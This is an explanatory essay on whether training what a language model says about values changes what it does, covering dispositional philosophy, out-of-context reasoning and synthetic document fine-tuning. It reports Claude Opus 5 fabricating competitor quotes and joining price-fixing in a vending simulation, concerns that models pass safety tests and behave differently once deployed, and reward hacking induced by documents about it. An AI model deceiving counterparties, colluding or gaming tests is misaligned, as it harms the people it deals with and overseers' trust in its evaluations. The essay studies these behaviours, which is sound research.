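# Whether training a language model's words changes its actions, and what that means for what it values

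## Words and actions as two parts of valuing

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies turn such models into assistants by training them, including on what to say about honesty, harm or their own character and on what to do when someone gives them work. An experimenter can change what a model says and measure what it does, or the reverse. The results bear on whether a developer can improve a model's conduct by teaching it to talk well, and on whether a model whose talk and conduct both fit a value can count as having that value. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, report that many scholars take valuing something to entail having various dispositions, meaning tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions, other things being equal. These include tendencies to say certain things and to act in certain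 ways.

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether it values honesty, and the assistant says it does and gives sensible reasons. Later, the same assistant runs a small business in a simulation and has to bargain with a supplier. It could get a better price by inventing a lower offer from a competitor. Something similar happened in a test by Andon Labs, which puts AI models in charge of simulated vending businesses. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Andon reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fabricated competitor quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It also proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices, and broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi. It once recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved toward similar coordination anyway.

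Such a pair of episodes has several possible explanations. The model may have learned to praise honesty when the topic comes up, with little connection to anything else. It may tend toward honesty, but a hard profit target outweighed that tendency. Or it may have treated the simulation as a game in which bluffing hurts nobody. One conversation and one simulated business aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. An experimenter can at least test whether the model's talk and its bargaining are connected by retraining how it talks about honesty and then checking whether it invents quotes less often.

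### How training changes a model

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means changing them. In pretraining, the longest stage, developers train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. The resulting model can continue a legal brief or a forum argument equally well and has no settled character of its own. Some developers then add a stage called midtraining before the training that makes the model an assistant or agent. In midtraining, the model usually still predicts text, but from a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, which can include documents about how the future assistant behaves.

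Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen body of text or tasks. If the text consists of chats, the model learns to produce the assistant's side of the conversation, so a chat about honesty trains it directly on first-person speech. The text can also consist of documents. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), these are machine-written articles, reports or stories, written as if some claim were true. Such a document can describe what an assistant values without the assistant speaking in it.

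In reinforcement learning, the model instead attempts a task many times, without anyone writing out the desired text. A person or an automatic scorer gives each attempt a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. Developers often use this method to train actions, such as fixing a program or completing a purchase, but they can also reward a model for what it says about itself. The method alone therefore doesn't show whether someone has trained words or actions.

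Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many experimenters freeze the original weights and train a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. A weight matrix W is a table of numbers with d rows and k columns. The adapter adds to it the product of two smaller matrices, B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns, so the model computes with W + BA. The rank, r, is small. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 8, the experimenter trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, which makes comparisons easy. But while the adapter is on, it affects calculations on every topic, so training it on essays about honesty can also change how the model writes code or negotiates.

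### Valuing as a pattern of dispositions

Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even while it sits dry in a jar. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, calls the event that sets off a disposition, such as putting the salt in water, its trigger, and the response its manifestation. Salt is an easy case because it has one typical trigger and one typical response. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that most of the words people use for minds name something less uniform. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, quotes Ryle's example of someone who believes that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin. This person says so and agrees with others who say so, but also skates warily, shudders, pictures disasters and warns other skaters. Ryle also imagined a skater who keeps insisting that the ice will hold but stays near the edge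 and calls his children away from the middle, so what he says doesn't alone settle what he believes.

Philosophers call this a multi-track disposition, one that shows up in many kinds of response. Daniel Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, compares it to a bank balance. A balance amounts to a large system of interlocked if-thens, not a heap of coins in a particular drawer. The bank will honor payments up to a certain sum, charge certain fees, release cash from its machines, and so on.

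Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, gives the idea an exact form. Take a disposition D and a single conditional, "if x were in situation S, x would do M." The conditional characterizes D adequately only if it meets two requirements:

- Everything that has D would do M in situation S, other things being equal.
- Whenever something manifests D, it does M, and S holds then or held earlier.

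If no single conditional meets both, D is multi-track. Her main example is fragility. "If struck with a hammer, it would break" may be true of every fragile thing, but it doesn't cover a glass that shatters when a soprano sings, though that glass also manifests its fragility. "If stressed in any way, it would break" covers that case but is false of a fragile vase that survives a change of temperature.

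Honesty raises the same problem. "If someone asks whether it values honesty, the model says yes" leaves out the model's refusal to invent a competitor's quote, which seems as good a manifestation of honesty as any. "In every situation that bears on honesty, the model is honest" includes the refusal, but it is false of a model that flatters one user about a bad poem and is honest nearly everywhere else. Vetter also describes a proposal by the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that helps explain how dispositions come in degrees. They link a disposition to an infinite number of very specific conditionals, and count one glass as more fragile than another if more of these are true of it. How many must be true for a glass to count as fragile at all depends on the context. On this view, a test of a model's honesty samples from an endless list of situations, and a test with only one kind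 of question samples them poorly.

Schwitzgebel built a theory of belief on Ryle's idea and then extended it to attitudes in general. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) says that having an attitude is mainly having a set of dispositions that matches the stereotype for that attitude, to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects. The stereotype is the cluster of properties that ordinary people would regard as characteristic of the attitude. His motto is that to have an attitude is "to live a certain way." A woman who values her marriage will tend to say that she does. She will also willingly put time into working through tensions, accept some cost to her career, and be alarmed if her husband's attitude seems to shift. A husband who complains that his wife doesn't value the marriage enough is usually complaining about these other things, not about what she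 says.

The dispositions are of three broad kinds: behavioral ones, which concern what a person says and does; cognitive ones, which concern the further mental states a person moves into, such as making plans or drawing conclusions; and phenomenal ones, which concern conscious experience. In a 2024 blog post, *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, Schwitzgebel gives the example of a father who wants his daughter to do well in school. The father encourages her and leaves her alone to do her homework. He feels good when she succeeds and anxious when she slacks. He makes plans around her education and rejects wishes that conflict with it. In Schwitzgebel's view, wanting her to do well is just having enough of this pattern. He thinks valuing differs from desiring only in emphasis, since the word "valuing" suggests something more lasting and closer to intellectual endorsement.

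This account can apply to systems built very differently from people, because it doesn't refer to neurons or stored sentences. Schwitzgebel imagines visitors from the star Beta Hydri who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, list molybdenum at higher prices, plan how to get more of it and feel pleasure when they succeed. He argues that before learning anything about what is inside the visitors, people on Earth would say that the visitors value molybdenum over gold. Other philosophers identify attitudes with an inner representation or some other hidden structure, so they would want to know what is inside the visitors first.

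Schwitzgebel also rejects the idea that an attitude consists in what someone sincerely endorses. He says this idea "encourages noxiously comfortable self-portraits", since a man who treats women as stupid could take comfort in his egalitarian opinions. For the attitudes that matter most morally, Schwitzgebel treats how a person describes his own attitude as a minor part of the pattern that makes up the attitude. If this carries over to models, a model's statement that it values honesty is some evidence that it does and a small part of valuing honesty, while the model's actions are a larger part.

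The phrase "other things being equal" matters because dispositions can fail to show themselves for all sorts of reasons, and some of those failures don't count. A man may believe there is beer in his fridge but deny it to a thirsty guest because he is stingy. A skater may know the ice is thin but not warn the others because he would enjoy seeing them fall in. Schwitzgebel treats such failures as excused, and says that no explicit rule separates the excused from the rest. He does suggest considering how widely the person can be expected to depart from the pattern, given this departure, and how much departures in those circumstances matter. He adds elsewhere that an excuse fails if accepting it would make the generalization useless.

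The invented quotes are a contained exception if the model bluffs only in settings it clearly treats as games and is honest with real suppliers. If it bluffs whenever someone gives it a profit target, commercial pressure is a poor excuse, because honesty is supposed to hold under ordinary conditions like that. The simulation alone doesn't show which is true of Claude Opus 5.

### In-between cases

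Schwitzgebel once had a nineteen-year-old neighbor, whom he calls Ethan. Ethan mentioned that he owned an expensive new pickup truck and that he unfortunately had to attend community college because he couldn't afford a four-year school. Schwitzgebel never asked whether Ethan thought a truck more important than a university education, but he supposes for the sake of the example that Ethan generally lived as if it were. It is then natural to say that Ethan valued the truck more, wanted it more, or believed it to be more important, and there is little reason to insist on just one of these descriptions. His actions and reactions make the attribution apt, even though he may never have put the preference into words and his one remark about college expressed regret.

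The opposite case is Juliet, a philosophy professor Schwitzgebel invented to represent implicit bias. Juliet has studied the evidence on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling, and defends it sincerely and often. Yet on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. A good essay from one of them surprises her more than an equally good essay from a white student would, and the bias affects her grading. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to be convinced by a black applicant than by a white one. She may know this about herself and try to correct it.

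Philosophers disagree about whether Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent. Some say she does because of what she affirms, and others say she doesn't because of how she reacts. Schwitzgebel thinks neither answer is right as a general description, because she has a large part of the pattern of dispositions that goes with the belief and lacks another large part. "Yes" is good enough if the only issue is which side she will take in a debate, and "no" is fair if one black student is advising another about whether to take her class. An accurate description has to specify which dispositions she has and which she lacks, and after that there is nothing more to discover about what she believes "deep down."

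The same treatment applies to valuing as well as belief. In-between valuing means having enough of the pattern that makes up valuing something that it would be wrong to say flatly that you don't value it, but too little to say flatly that you do. It is different from a weak preference or uncertainty. Schwitzgebel describes a mother, Geraldine, who confidently denies over lunch that her son smokes marijuana, but sees through his denials when he comes home at night with bloodshot eyes. Saying she is 60 percent confident would misdescribe her in both settings.

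This matters for measurement because experimenters usually report an average. A score of 50 percent on a test of honest conduct could come from a model that behaves unpredictably in every setting, or from one that is honest in all medical conversations and dishonest in all sales negotiations. The second model resembles another of Schwitzgebel's characters, who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. The average doesn't distinguish the two models, even though the difference matters to users.

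### The two tracks in a language model

A language model's verbal track is what it says about its values, its beliefs or how it would probably act, whether someone asks directly or the subject comes up in conversation. Its behavioral track is what it does when a task or situation calls for a value and no one has asked about that value.

A language model has a behavioral track as well as a verbal one, even though everything it produces is text. When an assistant sends an email or places an order, it does so by writing characters that other software carries out. The distinction between the tracks doesn't depend on bodily movement, even for people. A witness who gives a speech praising truthfulness and then commits perjury does both by talking, but in the speech she talks about truthfulness, while on the stand she faces a situation that calls for it. Similarly, "I would never invent a competitor's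 offer" belongs to a model's verbal track, and "Another supplier has offered us $1.10 a can," written to a supplier when no such offer exists, belongs to its behavioral track.

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, finds a similar distinction within text when he asks what it would take for a language model to believe something. He proposes a substitute notion, "belief*", which drops any commitment to consciousness. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, tends to rely on the fact when writing about other topics where it is relevant, rarely denies it, draws the obvious inferences, and keeps doing all this over time unless it receives contrary evidence. Only the first condition is about answering when asked, and the second comes close to a behavioral track made wholly of text.

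Unstable answers make it hard to attribute values to a model. In early 2025, Schwitzgebel found that ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes ranked waffles above eggs and sometimes eggs above waffles, and he declined to credit it with a belief* on the matter. Those models are old now, but a single answer still shows little about even the verbal part of valuing. An experimenter needs to ask about honesty in many phrasings before characterizing a model's answers about it.

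Conscious experience is separate from both words and actions, so counting a model's honest statements and honest emails doesn't measure it. Schwitzgebel gives experience a central place in belief, and concludes that an entity with no experiences at all could be at best an in-between believer.

Some tests that seem to measure a model's actions measure only its words. A multiple-choice item, for example, may describe a negotiation with a supplier and ask which of four replies the model would send. However detailed the story, the answer is a statement about what the model would probably do, so it belongs to the verbal track. The model picks from a list that already shows it the honest option, and no supplier receives the reply. To measure the behavioral track, the experimenter has to place the model in the negotiation, let it write the message itself, and then score the message. The scenario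 can be artificial, as long as the model has a task to do and nobody has raised the subject of honesty.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer or act. This reasoning can show whether honesty is part of the model's planning, so it is evidence about the cognitive part of the pattern. It doesn't fit neatly as either words or actions, because a line like "the supplier might check this, so I should be honest" is partly a remark about honesty and partly a step in the bargaining. A careful experimenter scores the reasoning separately from the interview answers and the final message.

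### Coupling and the transfer ratio

Cross-track coupling is the degree to which training that changes one track also changes the other. Measuring it requires training one track and checking whether the other changes. Agreement between the tracks differs from coupling in that it can be measured without training, for example by interviewing a model about honesty, watching it work, and comparing the results.

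A model's words and actions may agree because a single mechanism produces both, or because each was trained separately. Observing the agreement doesn't show which explanation is right, but changing one and checking whether the other changes does. Suppose a developer trained an assistant to speak well of honesty using one set of chats, and to negotiate honestly using rewards in a simulated market. Its words and actions agree, but if later training on talk alone leaves its bargaining exactly as it was, they are uncoupled. Words and actions can also be coupled without agreeing well. A model might profess honesty in 90 percent of interviews and practice it in 40 percent of tasks, yet every change in what it professes might bring an equal change in what it does.

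The transfer ratio puts a number on coupling:

transfer ratio = change in the untrained track ÷ change in the trained track

Both changes have to be measured on the same scale. If training raises stated honesty by 20 percentage points and honest conduct rises by 10, the ratio is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A ratio of 0 means that the words changed but the conduct didn't. A negative ratio means that the conduct got worse as the words got better, and a ratio above 1 means that the conduct changed more than the words. The ratio also depends on which of the two is trained, and the ratio for one can't be calculated from the ratio for the other. Training the same model's conduct up by 20 points, for example, might raise its stated honesty by only 2, a ratio of 0.1.

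The ratio needs careful interpretation. Twenty points on an interview and twenty points on a set of negotiations are comparable only in that both are percentages, and one score may be easier to change than the other. If a model already professes honesty 97 percent of the time, that figure can rise by at most three points, so the denominator is tiny and small measurement errors can change the ratio a lot. The ratio is therefore most informative alongside the raw changes and the starting points.

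A fair test also needs a comparison with neutral training data, because almost any fine-tuning changes a model somewhat. A model trained on a thousand essays about honesty may bargain differently just because it was trained on a thousand essays, whatever their subject. To measure this effect, researchers can train a second copy of the original model on essays of the same length and style about gardening. Suppose the gardening copy's honest conduct rises by 4 points and its stated honesty doesn't change. Then only 6 of the 10 points in the example above can be attributed to the essays' being about honesty, and the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

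The training text and the test must not overlap either. If one of the essays describes an assistant that declines to invent a supplier's quote, and the test is a negotiation with suppliers, the model may simply repeat what the assistant in the story did. Because the story demonstrates the conduct being tested, the experimenter has trained the model's actions as well as its words, while claiming to train only its words. Checking for shared sentences doesn't rule this out, since a story can demonstrate the same conduct in different words.

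Finally, the experimenter should measure behavior in unfamiliar settings. Valuing honesty is a multi-track disposition, so a change that shows up in only one sort of conversation might be a local habit. After training on essays about honesty in business, better tests would be whether the model admits a mistake in its own code or reports a failed experiment as failed. The settings should also give no hint that honesty is the subject. If the model's reasoning shows that it recognized a scenario as an honesty test, the scenario was an indirect way of asking about honesty, and the result should count as evidence about what the model says.

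## How descriptions and implanted facts turn into behavior

A model can learn a statement in training and act on it later, even when nothing in the prompt refers to it. This is the simplest way for text to change behavior, but it wasn't obvious that it would work. A model trained many times on the sentence "Pangolin answers in German" learns to complete that sentence. Replying in German to a question about the weather is a different task, and the question may share no words with the sentence. Researchers call it out-of-context reasoning when a model uses information from training that isn't in the prompt.

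Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) studied this ability in *Taken out of context* because they worried about safety tests. Models' training text includes papers and code describing such tests. A model that could recall these descriptions and act on them might pass a test without having seen an example of it, then behave differently once people were using it.

### Acting on a description

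The experimenters invented seven chatbots, each with an animal's name and one odd habit. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on descriptions of these habits but no examples of them. Then they gave the model a chatbot's name and a question, and counted the reply as a success if it fit that chatbot's habit. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

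Training on 300 identical copies of each description didn't work. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored at most 6 percent, compared with 2 percent before fine-tuning, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the automatic scoring. They then had ChatGPT rephrase each description 300 times, in sentences such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin," and checked by hand that none demonstrated a habit. Accuracy rose to 17 percent. They also added examples of three other chatbots at work, to teach the model that descriptions predict behavior, but these didn't raise accuracy without the paraphrases.

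The reason paraphrases matter so much remained unclear. One plausible reason is that a model can memorize a repeated sentence as a string of words, while 300 different sentences share little except their meaning. This explanation fits a related failure, in which a model fine-tuned on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" doesn't supply Smith's name when a new sentence starts with the office and leaves the name blank.

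In a harder, two-step test, the prompt referred to the chatbot only as "Latent's AI assistant." The model had to combine documents saying that the company Latent makes Pangolin with others saying that Pangolin answers in German. The best model averaged 9 percent across seven habits of very different difficulty, though with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time. Larger models did better on both the one-step and the two-step test. Some of this improvement has little to do with memory, because smaller models also do worse when the description is in the prompt.

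Recalling the descriptions was much easier for the models than acting on them. Even the smallest models learned to answer almost perfectly when asked in a new wording what a chatbot does. If the models' recall of a chatbot's description rose from zero to nearly 100 percent, while their score for acting as that chatbot rose by 15 points, the transfer ratio is about 0.15. This figure is rough because the two scores come from different prompts and scoring methods.

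A description with a weak effect on conduct can still have a large effect on what a model learns next. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, on the chatbot descriptions, but removed every mention of Pangolin's German from one copy's training text. They then used reinforcement learning to train both copies to write film reviews as Pangolin, with this reward:

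reward = positivity of the review (0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German

Nothing in the prompt mentioned German. The copy without the Pangolin descriptions never learned to earn the bonus for German, and its reward leveled off at 0.94. The other copy wrote 88 percent of its reviews in German after 500 training steps and reached a reward of 9.16. Presumably the descriptions led it to write in German now and then, and the reward reinforced this. Afterward it tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the habit no longer depended on the description. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report a related effect in Anthropic's Claude. Documents that discuss reward hacking (earning a reward by a trick that doesn't do the intended task) can make it more or less common without demonstrating it.

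### Statements against demonstrations

Nothing else in the fine-tuning text contradicted what it said about Pangolin. In ordinary training, however, a model may read that it behaves one way while being trained to behave another way. Meinke and Evans (2023) deliberately created such a conflict in *Tell, Don't Show*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, a small assistant model, on 24 example chats. In these chats, the assistant always refused to give advice about an ailing body part, beginning its reply with "Sorry," and always helped with a broken object such as a chair, beginning with "Sure."

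The same fine-tuning included plain statements about a few body parts and objects that never came up in the chats. Some statements said that the assistant should answer questions about a certain body part, contrary to the pattern in the chats. GPT-4 supplied 200 phrasings, in line with the earlier finding about paraphrases. Meinke and Evans then asked about those body parts and compared the model with a copy trained on the chats alone:

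effect = log(p(Sure) ÷ p(Sorry)) with statements − log(p(Sure) ÷ p(Sorry)) without them

Here p is the probability the model gives to each opening word. The experimenters reversed the sign where the statements called for a refusal, so a positive effect always means the model moved toward the behavior the statements called for.

The average effect over 20 repetitions was 0.58, with a margin of error of 0.36. This multiplies the odds of "Sure" by about 1.8, which would raise a 1 percent chance to just under 2 percent. Meinke and Evans describe it as a rise from 1 percent to 3 percent. At either rate, the assistant would still refuse nearly every time. Adding accurate statements about the items in the chats should have shown the model that such statements were trustworthy, but it didn't strengthen the effect.

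Meinke and Evans used a second task to test whether larger models gave more weight to statements. Models wrote short profiles of teachers from various countries, and the statements about whether a country's teachers were mostly men or women conflicted with the pattern in the examples. The statements again had a small but consistent effect, and further checks ruled out keyword matching as the explanation. The effect grew only a little between models with 330 million weights and models with 175 billion. These models are old now, but the experiment shows that a description can have little effect because the model fails to act on it or because the model has learned a contrary habit from examples.

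### Working backward from behavior to a description

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model can also work backward from a behavior to the description that matches it. Abduction means inferring the explanation that best fits an observation, such as inferring from a wet lawn that it rained. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots. Two were versions of Pangolin and Albatross, and the third, Axolotl, uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies displayed one of the chatbots' habits, and asked for its name and how it behaves.

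GPT-4o became more likely to call itself Pangolin after a run of German replies. It mostly failed to identify the other two chatbots, and it was less likely to give the name Axolotl after replies full of words starting with vowels than after no replies. It was better at describing a chatbot's habit than at naming the chatbot, but the habit was visible in the conversation, so describing it didn't require remembering the descriptions.

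In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o on replies in which the share of words starting with a vowel rose from about a third to more than 90 percent. A copy already trained on descriptions of Axolotl learned this pattern more strongly than a copy that hadn't been. As with the German film reviews, the description made a matching behavior easier to train.

### How synthetic documents implant a fact

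If 300 paraphrases of one sentence work better than 300 copies, thousands of different documents that all take the same claim for granted might work better still. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) follows this idea. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, give a procedure that later experiments largely copy, and one of their examples is the false claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F:

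1. The experimenter provides a "universe context," a detailed account of a world in which the claim is true. For the cake, it would explain what the extra heat does to the batter and how bakeries work with it.
2. From this account, the experimenter draws a list of key facts, such as the oven temperature and the equally bad advice to use frozen butter.
3. For each key fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as a textbook or a news article.
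4. The model turns each type into several specific ideas, perhaps a safety notice for a hotel kitchen or a review of a new oven.
5. It writes several documents for each idea.
6. It criticizes and revises each document, to make it more realistic and more consistent with the universe context.

The experimenter then fine-tunes another model on the documents as if they were ordinary pretraining text. For a document made up of the text pieces w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, training reduces this quantity:

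loss = −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + log p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + …]

Each term depends on the probability the model gave to the next piece of text, given everything before it. A model that treats 450°F as the normal temperature for cakes can more easily predict the hotel notice, the oven review and thousands of other documents, though nobody asks it about cakes or rewards it for an answer.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, refined the procedure and measured its results in more depth. For each false fact, they trained a low-rank adapter for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) each. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without these precautions, models kept mentioning the implanted fact when it wasn't relevant. For example, a model trained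 on a false account of how a drug for the nerve disease ALS won approval brought up the drug when someone asked for advice about a career in health policy.

They also varied the documents and found that consistency with the universe context and a clear statement of the claim mattered much more than realism. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, training on paraphrases of the universe context produced about the same answers to direct questions as training on many kinds of document. But models trained on the varied documents used the fact much more when reasoning about related subjects. Two models can therefore learn to say the same thing about cakes but differ in how much they tend to use it in other reasoning. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report mostly following this version of the procedure.

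### How deep an implanted belief goes

Slocum and colleagues use the term "belief depth" for the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like something the model learned in ordinary pretraining. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, from four classes of plausibility:

- Events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. One example is that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Nothing in the model's memory contradicts such a claim.
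- Events before the cutoff, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022. The training text contradicts this, but basic knowledge of the world doesn't.
- Subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Egregious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

They compared SDF with two methods that need less compute. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) for each fact and kept the most effective one. They also used AlphaEdit, a mechanistic editing method that locates the weights tying a subject to a fact about it and changes them directly.

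The tests of generality checked whether a model used a fact that the task didn't mention. In one test, the model did a practical job that depended on the fact, such as writing the program for a smart oven. In another, it answered a question about a consequence of the fact, such as safety rules in a commercial bakery. The most indirect test asked for a rough estimate of a quantity several steps removed from the fact. For example, what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run, so a model that takes 450°F to be normal should give a different estimate. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each response fit the false fact or the true one, and the experimenters excluded responses that didn't clearly fit either.

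SDF and prompting both passed these tests for most facts, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. AlphaEdit makes edits of the form "the capital of France is Rome," and a detailed story is hard to break into such sentences. SDF's success is more surprising than prompting's, because a task with tools and technical requirements looks nothing like the articles and textbooks in the fine-tuning text. SDF's success also clearly shows that training a model on text that only states something can change what the model does when it works on a task.

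Slocum and colleagues tested the robustness of the implanted beliefs in three ways. They told a model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They showed it a passage containing the implanted fact and asked what was wrong with the passage. They also had a second model argue against the fact for four turns, pointing out contradictions. Most SDF beliefs survived, while beliefs from prompting often did not. The SDF models often tried to persuade the second model that the fact was true, citing details from the universe context.

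In Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, no way of extending the reasoning reliably weakened the implanted facts either. The model changed its answer partway through in at most 10 percent of cases. In one response it gave 350°F as the common advice but still settled on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suspect that reasoning training hasn't given models much practice in questioning what they already take to be true.

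The last set of tests examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers and labels a statement true or false depending on whether the sum exceeds a threshold. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually labeled the implanted facts true and the real facts they replaced false. This happened with both SDF and prompting, so this probe couldn't distinguish a belief the model keeps in debate from one it abandons.

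Slocum and colleagues therefore built a harder test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, added 20 facts that they did not implant, then trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested whether it could classify the remaining one. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of the SDF-implanted events from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. Detecting a falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may have picked up some other trace of the synthetic documents, which, for instance, contain more words of surprise than ordinary web text.

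SDF worked worst on egregious falsehoods, which were less likely to survive scrutiny and which the probes could distinguish from genuine knowledge. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer, relative to the true one, predicted fairly well how successfully SDF would implant it. The gravity example also shows that failure can be partial. Both Slocum and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on the false law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as wrong when asked to examine the law itself. A test that only asked the model which law is correct would have missed the change in how it solved problems.

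Implanting a fact can also change a model's unrelated beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes a model with 3 billion parameters in which SDF shifted related beliefs, as expected, but also unrelated ones. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the unrelated beliefs shifted less, but the related ones didn't always change to match the implanted fact.

### Believing and playing a believer

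Most of these tests score what a model writes, and an actor could write the same things without believing them. Someone playing a flat-earther will describe the edge of the world, explain away satellite photographs and refuse to board a ship. Language models take on characters easily, and a model may treat a plain statement of something absurd as a cue to play along. A high score on a belief test could therefore mean that training has taught the model to play a character who holds the belief.

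A model can do well on the easier tests by only pretending to believe a false account. When Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that the account was true, it scored well on open questions and on multiple-choice questions that offered the true answer next to the false one. When they also told it to scrutinize its own reasoning, its score dropped sharply, while models trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF) mostly kept their answers under the same instruction.

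The debate results are weaker evidence than they seem against the objection that SDF models are only playing a part. A good actor stays in character when another character argues with him, and a model that defends 450°F with invented bakery science behaves as someone playing that part would. Asking a model to find the error in a passage, or telling it to answer according to what it actually believes, is a better test because it invites the model to drop the part. SDF models usually missed the error, except with the least plausible facts. But a model that had learned to play the part in every setting would also appear to believe the implanted facts in these tests.

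Slocum and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing the training instead of the questions. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on chats that opened by telling the assistant that certain facts were false and that it must pretend they were true. When they removed this instruction, the model went back to the true facts. In another, they began every synthetic document with a warning that it had been written to make a model believe something false. The model still absorbed all but the egregious claims. So pretense taught in training can disappear when the instruction to pretend is removed, whereas ordinary SDF produces answers that need no such instruction.

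However, an instruction to pretend blocked the belief completely only in chats, and it had a weaker effect when the experimenters put it at the top of documents. They suggest that in chats, the model attributes the false claims to a character other than its usual truthful one. That would explain the results, but they didn't observe it directly.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept whatever fact they put in a labeled slot in its prompt, so the objection applies especially strongly to their work. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the slot, and then tested the model with new facts. They counted a response as a success only if the model acted on the fact without saying where it came from. On simple questions, success rose from 9 percent in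 the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000. But when a user pushed back over several turns, the model gave up its facts more often than SDF models did.

Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden disbelief with a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a model's intermediate activations are pushing it toward, even if it never writes them. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" showed up while the model was answering. In the original model, these words were prominent when the slot held a false fact. In the trained model, they were about as rare as when a model recalls something true. An ordinary SDF model showed few of them for the false fact it had learned and many for other false facts. If the models were privately rejecting these claims while answering as if they were true, the lens should have had a good chance of detecting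 this.

This evidence is also limited, because a model could represent pretense without involving the word "false." Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for acting on a fact without citing the prompt, but they warn that this could teach it to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more than before. For facts about the model's own situation, they measured only behavior and don't claim that the model believed them. That restriction matters for research on values because a statement about what a model values is also about the model itself.

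On Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, whether a model is pretending depends on its other dispositions. A pretender stops when the game ends, when going on would hurt someone, or when he has to bet his own money. A model that used 450°F in all such circumstances and never treated it as false would have most of what makes up a belief, apart from any conscious experience. The model with the false law of gravity relies on the law in its calculations but rejects it on reflection, so it is an in-between believer, and neither "it believes the law" nor "it is pretending" describes it well.

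### A new belief and a new value

Slocum and colleagues tested only beliefs about how the world is, and they say that they left out beliefs about what is good or right. The difference matters because a belief about the world affects action through reasoning, combined with aims the model already has. Llama tended to give useful baking advice both before and after it was told about 450°F. Its advice changed because it had a new view of what makes a good cake.

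Suppose a developer wants to stop an assistant from inventing competitors' quotes, and fine-tunes it on thousands of documents saying that suppliers always check such quotes and refuse to deal with anyone they catch. The assistant may well stop inventing quotes, but the training has only changed what it believes about suppliers. It still wants a low price, and it bargains honestly because it expects to be caught if it lies. If a supplier then mentions that it has no way of checking, the assistant would probably start inventing quotes again. An assistant that values honesty would stay truthful in that negotiation too. An experimenter can therefore tell the two apart by testing the assistant where honesty no longer helps it get a low price.

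Training on opinions comes closer to training on values. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers trained models on liberal and conservative conversations and on synthetic documents. They report that the political shift got smaller as questions moved further from the training topics, but still affected the models' behavior on a task that measures gender bias. Here too, a score on direct questions would have been a poor measure of how far the change had spread.

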